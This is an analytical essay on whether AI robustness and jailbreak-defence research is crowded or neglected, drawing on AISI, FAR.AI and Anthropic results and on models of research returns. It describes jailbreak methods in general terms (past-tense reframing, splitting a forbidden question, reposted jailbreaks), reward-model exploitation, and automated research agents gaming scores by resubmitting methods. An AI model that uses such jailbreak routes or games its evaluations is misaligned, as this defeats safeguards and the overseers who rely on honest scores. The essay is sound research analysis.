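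These were small models doing simple tasks. AISI's evidence comes from commercial systems and supports the same conclusion. AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with how well they withstood attackers in a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies had met people who expected smarter models to understand what an attacker was trying to do and refuse, but so far AISI had seen little sign of this.

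A more recent case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a capable model that anyone can download. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that it refused every harmful request they made directly. With three simple jailbreaks, they got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tested. Someone had posted one of the three on social media for the previous version. It took about 15 minutes to use, needed no changes and worked every time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, unlike Claude Opus 4 under the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

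This limits what the better-defended companies can achieve. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. If the gap is the same for dangerous abilities, perfect safeguards on the leading models would keep those abilities from a determined attacker for about eight months. AISI thinks such a delay is worth having because governments and companies can use it to prepare. It is still a much smaller benefit than stopping the attacker for good.

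### Two ways to measure progress

Rando and colleagues concluded that the move to language models had made things worse. Their paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference. They had earlier warned that another decade of work "may fail", and in this paper they wrote that it "may be failing".

Part of their case is that the attacker has become stronger, since a jailbreaker faces no limit on the input and with an open model can change the model too. Defenders have also lost their best tool, a reliable automatic attack. Computers used to find the worst possible change to an image far better than people could, but in early 2025 people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. This made it hard to generate good examples for adversarial training. Companies also updated their models without notice, so one team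 often couldn't repeat another's result.

AISI's automated attack weakens the point about tools. It came a year after Rando and colleagues first wrote, and it beat classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. Better attacks can break existing defenses, but defenders also need them to test whether defenses work, as the re-testing of image defenses showed.

Rando and colleagues accepted that newer models are probably harder to attack on average. But they judged models by the worst case, meaning whether a capable attacker can still get a harmful answer at all, and by that standard they saw hardly any improvement. The people who report progress mostly measure how difficult an attack is instead. AISI measures this in hours of expert work, FAR.AI in dollars and Anthropic in failures per thousand attempts.

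AISI's results support both claims. Its testers broke every system, so there was no progress in the worst case, but breaking them took about 40 times as long. Davies reported this increase and said in the same talk that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

The effort required by the easiest known attack is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs, just as measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound for image classifiers. AISI needed seven hours of expert work with the methods it had in 2025, but after somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next person may need 15 minutes.

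Still, the difficulty of an attack is a sensible measure for much of the misuse that worries people. The amateurs in Greenblatt's example can't spend months developing a new attack, so a 40-fold increase in difficulty could stop most of them. It would do much less to stop a government laboratory, or a skilled person who published a working jailbreak for everyone else.

The measure is least reassuring for the other route to catastrophe, in which a training process exploits a reward model. Training a large model can routinely involve hundreds of thousands of scored answers. Defenses that work by banning human attackers for suspicious behavior, or by making the search too tedious for them to continue, have no obvious counterpart there. Most of the gains since 2023 therefore bear on misuse, and would be less encouraging to a newcomer who worried mainly about misaligned AI systems.

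Rando and colleagues also responded to the view that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial images. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole without ever labeling a cat as guacamole, while a language model only has to avoid certain answers, which sounds simpler. But an attacker can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones, so developers can't always say which answers the model should avoid. Anthropic's narrower target avoids part of this problem because it defines failure as one strategy working on most of eight questions.

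### Who paid for the gains

Davies and AISI both attribute the improvement mainly to effort and investment by companies, which means the added effort did help. This doesn't explain why the companies made that effort, and two kinds of motive are hard to separate.

Ordinary commercial pressure doesn't explain the pattern very well. Few customers will notice whether a chatbot can resist a skilled person who wants help with a biological weapon, yet the defenses are strongest there. The same models could often be jailbroken within minutes on subjects that seem more likely to embarrass a company in public. All four companies that FAR.AI tested faced commercial pressure, but an attacker could beat two companies' safeguards for less than $300. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 was no better in the other areas.

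People worried about catastrophe played a large part in developing the best-documented defense. Sharma and colleagues say they did the work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to match safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. The later paper thanks Holden Karnofsky, whose work at GiveWell underlies the neglectedness framework, for feedback, and AISI and FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system. The 2025 paper had about 40 authors and the 2026 paper had 29. These were large teams for one defense but small compared with the thousands of people who had published on adversarial examples.

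The same policy gave Anthropic a commercial reason to make the classifiers work. It allows the company to release a more capable model only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and Anthropic hoped the classifiers would do this for models with dangerous knowledge of weapons. Safety-minded people had made robustness a requirement for selling the product, and the company then paid for the work as it would for any other requirement.

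Critch's old objection is also strongest in this situation. Better safeguards let the company release a more capable model sooner, so the public has less time to prepare for what the model can do.

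## What slow progress implies about crowding

In 2023 FAR.AI's researchers and Aidan O'Gara drew opposite conclusions from the same ten years of slow progress. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which FAR.AI published in March, rated robustness low for neglectedness and low to medium for tractability. The researchers put more hope in alignment methods that would work even if models stayed vulnerable. In December O'Gara wrote that more people should work on robustness because slow progress showed the problem was not on course to be solved.

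Both conclusions rest on an assumption beyond the record of slow progress. FAR.AI's researchers had to assume that the next person would achieve about as little as earlier ones did, while O'Gara had to assume that more people, or different ones, would speed up progress.

Suppose two equally important problems have each had 1,000 researchers for ten years, and one is half solved while the other is a tenth solved. The slower problem has 1.8 times as much left to gain, which supports O'Gara, but it has progressed at a fifth of the speed, which supports FAR.AI. If both continue at their past speeds, a newcomer does five times as much good on the faster one. The slower problem is the better choice only if those speeds are about to change, or if the newcomer differs in some useful way from the people who have already tried.

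Both sides gave some reasons for their assumptions. O'Gara pointed out that language models had received much less attention than image classifiers, that text might be easier to defend than images, and that a company can block attackers it catches. FAR.AI's researchers thought most of the easy work on fixing the problem had been done, but that there was still easy work to do on understanding it, because few people had studied highly capable systems facing realistic attackers. They suggested measuring how robustness changes as models grow, which FAR.AI later did. Both sides would have given similar advice to someone who was selective about projects.

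O'Gara also expected the AI safety field to reach about 10,000 people by the end of the decade and doubted that its most popular subjects, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight, could absorb them all. Robustness looked crowded in 2023, but if the field grew that much, the alternatives would become more crowded too.

### Why progress was slow

Four explanations fit the record, and they give a newcomer different advice.

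| Why progress was slow | What a newcomer should expect |
|---|---|
| The problem is very hard | To do about as badly as everyone else, unless they have a new kind of idea |
| Researchers studied the wrong threat models | To do much better by choosing a threat model that matters |
| Researchers tested their defenses badly | To waste less time, but not necessarily to find a defense that works |
| Researchers had too little computing power | To do well at a rich company and badly elsewhere |

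There is strong evidence that the problem is hard. Outside testers have continued to break the safeguards of well-funded companies, and repaired Go programs have lost to new adversaries. FAR.AI's researchers reported that an adversary that started out playing at random could beat KataGo decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received. Against a hardened version it needed 6%, which is about 20 times as much but still a small fraction.

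They also gave a reason to doubt that a newcomer can avoid the difficulty by picking a neglected part of the field. They expected that anyone who solved reward hacking, or built a truly robust version of Redwood's injury classifier, could adapt the solution to many other robustness problems. If so, these special cases are about as hard as the general problem, and the thousands of people who failed at the general problem have in effect already tried them.

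That argument is weaker for less ambitious goals. The same researchers thought it might be enough to guarantee that a model never makes a catastrophic mistake, even if attackers can still make it do silly things. Achieving this wouldn't amount to solving image classification. Anthropic chose a limited goal of this kind when it tried to stop universal jailbreaks for weapons questions, and safeguards against biological misuse have improved much more than most others. This gives some support to the view that earlier researchers had chosen the wrong threat models, but it isn't conclusive, because companies also put more money and effort into these safeguards than into others.

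Schwinn and colleagues blame the slow progress on the pursuit of benchmark scores without rigorous tests. They point to more than 50 defenses from top machine learning venues that other teams later broke, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses were published.

The record for small color images rose much more slowly after 2020, even though adaptive attacks were routine by then. This suggests that bad testing wasn't the main obstacle, since progress should otherwise have sped up once the tests improved. It doesn't show that better tests were useless, because the early gains may have been the easy ones. With a good test, researchers can see which defenses to abandon, but they still have to find one that works.

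Schwinn and colleagues feared that bad testing would do more damage with language models. Image researchers could easily check for a faulty test by letting the attacker change the picture without limit. The attack should then always succeed, since the attacker can replace the picture with a different one. Jailbreakers already have no limit on what they type, and in early 2025 they still often needed a lot of manual work to succeed, so a failed attack was weak evidence that the defense worked. Re-testing other people's defenses had also become expensive, and Schwinn and colleagues doubted that many researchers would have the resources or the incentive to do it.

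Their remedy is to study smaller problems with clear answers. For example, researchers could test whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which is easier to check than whether an answer is harmful. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the user types a hidden phrase. An attack on that model has a definite goal, and the researchers know that at least one successful input exists.

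This advice is nearly the opposite of what people recommend if they think the old threat models were too artificial. The small-perturbation problem was also simple and measurable, and critics complained that it had little to do with real attacks. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this danger. People found that they could jailbreak most leading models by putting a harmful request in the past tense, which the automatic attacks of the time had missed. A newcomer who blames bad measurement for the slow progress would work on the secret key, while one who blames unrealistic threat models would attack a complete commercial system. Both might be right to join the field, even though they disagree about what it needs most.

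The evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power explains the slow progress. Larger networks and more synthetic images produced much of the later progress on image benchmarks, and companies could afford defenses that universities couldn't. Schwinn and colleagues note that even the smallest language models in robustness benchmarks had more than 7 billion parameters, and they think academics are unlikely to lead large-scale work on alignment. But closing the gap on the main image benchmark with existing methods would take about a billion times the computing power that the 2024 record holder used, so for images a shortage of computing power can't be the whole explanation. Where computing power is the main obstacle, the number of researchers is the wrong measure of crowding.

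### How much of the earlier work counts

According to O'Gara, Carlini has estimated that about 90% of published defenses are roughly useless. That makes the field a tenth as crowded as it looks, but only for someone whose own work would be much more useful than the average.

Effective effort is the part of a field's work that bears on the problem in question and survives proper testing. Suppose a field has R researchers and a share s of their work is effective, while a share s′ of the newcomer's work would be. The existing researchers do as much as R × s fully effective people, and the newcomer adds s′. If returns are logarithmic in effective effort, only the proportional increase matters. For the newcomer, the field is then as crowded as a field of this size in which everyone's work is equally effective:

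equivalent size = R × s ÷ s′

The table uses a field of 1,000 researchers, 3% of whose work is effective.

| Share of the newcomer's work that is effective | Equivalent size of the field |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 300 |
| 30% | 100 |
| 100% | 30 |

A newcomer who is no better than the others faces the full 1,000, however bad the earlier work was. If much of that work was wasted, the field is less crowded, but the same share of the newcomer's work would be wasted too.

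The 3% might arise because a tenth of the work deals with failures that could contribute to a catastrophe, and 30% of that work holds up. A newcomer who works only on those failures, but is no better than others at building defenses, has an s′ of 30%. The field is then equivalent to one of 100 people. The 30% success rate applies to everyone and cancels out, so the newcomer's whole advantage comes from choosing the right problem.

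For this person, robustness would be five times as crowded as a field of 20, instead of 50 times. The comparison assumes they would do typical work in the smaller field. If much of the work there is also useless and they would do better there too, its headcount should be discounted in the same way. Someone who discounts only one field's headcount for useless work will favor that field.

Better testing can also raise s′. Suppose three ideas in ten are sound and each idea takes six months to develop. A researcher who develops all ten spends 30% of the time on sound ones. A second researcher who can expose a bad idea after one month spends 18 months on the three sound ideas and seven months on the rest, so 72% of the time goes to sound ones. If none of the ideas is sound, the second researcher only finds this out sooner.

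It is hard to know one's own s′ in advance. The inventors of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also argued that theirs were different. A newcomer can check beforehand whether a problem bears on catastrophe and whether an employer has enough computing power, but not whether their defense will survive attack, so their confidence that it will shouldn't count for much.

O'Gara mentioned that another way to be useful in a wasteful field is to steer other researchers toward better subproblems. Raising the effective share of 1,000 people's work from 3% to 4% is equivalent to adding ten fully effective researchers, while a newcomer's own research adds one at most. A convincing re-test of bad defenses or a good benchmark might achieve this. A large field is an advantage for this kind of work because there are more people to redirect.

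### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Nobody knows how many researcher-years robustness will take, even to within a factor of ten. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt, who developed the formula behind 80,000 Hours' framework, proposed a way to reason about such problems. It assumes each problem has a fixed difficulty D, measured in total work, and stays entirely unsolved until the work done reaches D, when it is completely solved.

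If people have very little idea of D, a simple starting point is that each doubling of the work is equally likely to contain the solution, up to some limit b. This is called a log-uniform prior. After z researcher-years without success, everything below z is ruled out, and the remaining possibilities run from z to b. The chance that the next researcher-year solves the problem is then

1 ÷ (z × ln(b ÷ z))

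where ln is the natural logarithm. The table sets the limit at a million researcher-years.

| Researcher-years without success | Chance that one more year solves it | Chance that doubling the total work solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 0.0004 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 15% |

A newcomer is about 50 times as likely to solve the problem that has had 100 years of work as the one that has had 10,000. This supports the usual advice to avoid crowded fields, and it counts against the view that a long record of failure is itself a reason to join.

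The last column, which corresponds to tractability, counts against FAR.AI's rating. Tractability is higher for the problem with the longer record of failure, because researchers have already ruled out more of the range. The long failure is a drawback, but z already accounts for it. Someone who gives the field a low neglectedness score because many people have worked on it, and then a low tractability score only because those people failed, may be counting the same fact twice. Justifying the low tractability score requires knowing something more, such as why the defenses failed.

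One such reason is that the problem may be impossible. Suppose that before any work began, there was an even chance that it was impossible, and that its difficulty was otherwise log-uniform between one and a million years of work. After 100 years without success, the chance that it can be solved is 40%. After 10,000 years it is 25%. Allowing for impossibility raises the smaller field's advantage from 50-fold to 80-fold.

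The model can also account for wasted effort. If only 3% of the 10,000 years were on target, z is 300 and each further year of on-target work has about a 0.0004 chance of success, 19 times the original figure. A newcomer who spends 30% of the time on target has a chance of about 0.00012 a year, nearly six times the original. The correction doesn't raise the chance for a newcomer who spends only 3% of the time on target.

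The limit of a million years is a guess, but raising it a thousandfold, to a billion, cuts the chance for the larger field by a factor of only about 2.5. The shape of the prior is also a choice, and Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, in which the chance is a constant divided by z. A commenter on *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why anyone should expect difficulty to follow that pattern and whether any set of solved problems supported it.

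Cotton-Barratt mentioned cases where a smooth prior is clearly wrong. People may know a slow, reliable method and be unsure only whether a faster one exists. The image benchmark is roughly like this, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated what it would take to reach the ceiling by enlarging existing methods. In other cases, people can see that no solution is close. Another $100 won't produce a working fusion reactor this afternoon, even though the formula gives it some chance.

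The assumption that a problem is either solved or not is the hardest to defend for robustness. It implies that research achieves nothing by making a jailbreak take seven hours instead of ten minutes, though that may be enough to stop an amateur. The assumption suits someone who needs a reward model that a powerful system can't exploit at all, but it is much too pessimistic for someone who wants to prevent misuse by making it harder.

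It also doesn't matter much whether the newcomer personally finds the solution. In Cotton-Barratt (2014), *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, extra work is valuable mostly because it leads to a solution sooner. If 2,000 people are working on the problem when someone solves it, one extra researcher-year earlier on brings the solution forward by a two-thousandth of a year, or a little over four hours.

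A crowded field that makes slow progress can still be worth joining if the problem is important enough. Cotton-Barratt uses nuclear fusion as an example, guessing that the world spends $5 billion a year on research and that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year. If there is a 50% chance of success by the time the total work has grown a hundredfold, each extra dollar does about $22 of good.

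### Other large fields

Falling returns per researcher are common, and they don't always go with slow progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues reported that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked. An earlier version of the paper estimated that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by a little under half, so growth per unit of research effort had fallen by a factor of 41.

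One of Bloom and colleagues' main examples is chip design, where each doubling of chip density takes more researchers than the last. They suggest that research productivity fell so quickly in this field because research effort rose so sharply. Yet chips kept improving quickly. Robustness research was also crowded but made slow progress, so the speed of progress is a poor guide to how crowded a field is.

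Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute part of this account. They followed US companies' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. Growth in patents was still associated with growth in output per worker, but companies' average growth, after allowing for patents, had declined. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, researchers were as productive as ever and something else was holding back growth.

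Robustness research has a similar measurement problem, because gains in robust accuracy slowed a great deal while the output of papers never did.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied how the size of a field affects its new ideas, using 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Their measure of disruption is high when later papers cite a paper instead of the older work it drew on. The share of papers that disrupted earlier work more than they developed it was 49% in subjects that publish 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger subjects.

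| Papers a year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

"Highly disruptive" here means in the top 5% of all papers. Larger subjects still produce more of these papers in total, but fewer for each additional paper published. A subject gains about one highly disruptive paper for every 33 added as it grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, and one for every 375 as it grows from 10,000 to 100,000.

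Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, so authors stay close to those papers. And when many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention and none of them spreads through the whole field.

If this is right, a newcomer to a crowded field is more likely to find a good idea that others have passed over, but will have more trouble getting anyone to notice it. Getting noticed is less of a problem for someone who works at an AI company and can put a defense directly into its products.

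The study is only weak evidence about robustness research. By Carlini's list, the field published about 2,000 papers a year, which is small by the study's standards, but it could also count as part of AI research, which is far larger. In their supplement, Chu and Evans consider whether a subject's age, rather than its size, is the real cause, since a young subject may explore many directions, settle on a productive one and then grow. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but couldn't rule out other causes. They also concede that a subject can make progress while its famous papers stay the same. Molecular biology has kept progressing, for example, even though its most-cited article dates from 1976 and has ranked first since 1982.

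### FAR.AI's forecast

FAR.AI's researchers estimated a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. Each case has different implications for someone deciding whether to join the field.

Hope of solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrived rested on a sudden insight or on robustness improving steadily alongside AI's general abilities. FAR.AI's researchers thought people who expected transformative AI to take many decades could reasonably be more hopeful. The limited progress of the previous ten years was discouraging for anyone who expected it within the next ten.

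Cotton-Barratt's model gives a similar figure under some assumptions, although FAR.AI's researchers didn't use it. If 10,000 researcher-years of work have already been done and the upper limit is a million, a 20% chance of success requires about 15,000 more. That is seven or eight years of work for 2,000 full-time researchers, or 30 years for 500. The earlier estimates of the field's size covered this whole range, so the model can't show whether 20% was too high or too low.

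A deadline also reduces the value of joining the field. An extra researcher-year matters only if the field would otherwise reach the deadline just short of a solution. If the field will have done 25,000 researcher-years of work by then, one more raises the chance of success by about 0.000009, less than half the figure for a problem with no deadline.

FAR.AI's researchers thought a solution was more likely later, when far more effort would go into the problem. Once a large part of the economy depended on AI systems that people could exploit, spending on robustness might match today's spending on information security, or even a country's defense budget. AI systems would also make the research cheaper by doing some of it. Attackers would have the same help, but defenders could still win if there were defenses that are hard to find but very hard to break once found. Cryptography followed this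 pattern. For decades, people broke nearly every new cipher. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, adopted in 2001, was still secure in practice when FAR.AI's researchers wrote.

They thought robustness might never be solved because advances in machine learning tend to help both attackers and defenders. They also pointed out that human intelligence doesn't protect people from manipulation, and that cult members have given up their possessions and even their lives.

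If most of the work will happen after transformative AI arrives, today's field is tiny compared with the future one, however crowded it looks. That doesn't make it a good field to join now, because later researchers would probably find most of what a newcomer could, and quickly. Early work is valuable mainly if people need it early. On FAR.AI's account they do, because developers will use vulnerable AI systems to help align the first transformative ones. A newcomer who accepts the forecast should choose work that would help during that period, even if it falls well short of a solution. FAR.AI prefers fault-tolerant methods for the same reason.

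### Researchers who cost $4 an hour

AI systems have started to do some of this research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team tried to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behavior in a small open model. Two of the ten were giving in to jailbreaks and obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads.

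Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the existing research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and post the score for the others to see. The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvements also held on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems people had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that trained the models, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

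A laboratory can therefore run about 37 agents for the price of one researcher. Suppose a field of 1,000 people replaces 100 of them with agents at the same cost. It now has 900 people and 3,750 agents, which is the equivalent of 4,650 people if an agent does as much as a person, or 1,275 if it does a tenth as much. The field has grown in both cases, but a newcomer who counts only the people would conclude that it had become less crowded.

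Even a count of agents would be hard to interpret, because agents tend to have the same ideas. In the experiments on flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. Thousands of agents working on variations of one idea aren't equivalent to thousands of people with different ideas. But Chen and colleagues found no link between the variety of the agents' ideas and their scores. When they forced two agents to be more original, one resulting method did much better in a broader audit and the other did worse.

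Agents also need a score to improve. They can work on failures that already have benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents may help little with failures that nobody has measured or that appear only after a model has worked for days. The measurable parts of robustness could therefore become very crowded while other parts stay almost empty. If researchers follow Schwinn and colleagues' advice to make vague problems measurable, agents will be able to work on those problems too.

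This could repeat the image researchers' mistakes much faster. The jailbreak benchmarks used three kinds of attack, such as asking the model to play a role, and an attacker who knows how a new defense works can design a fourth. Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from the agents and checked the results with simulated conversations, which helps. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted a method it had already tried, in case random variation raised its score.

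Whether cheap researchers will speed up robustness research depends on why it was slow. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes a similar point about the whole economy, which needs an "army of researchers" if the problem is falling output per researcher, but perhaps not if the problem lies elsewhere. If robustness is simply hard, much more effort could help a great deal. In Cotton-Barratt's model, raising the total from 10,000 researcher-years to 100,000 gives a 50% chance of a solution. If the problem is bad tests or irrelevant threat models, agents will produce more of the same work until someone gives them a better target.

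The two cases leave different work for a human newcomer. In a field with the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, an extra year of ordinary work brings a solution forward by about five minutes. But someone who spends that year building the first test that measures a dangerous failure could redirect a large part of the field.
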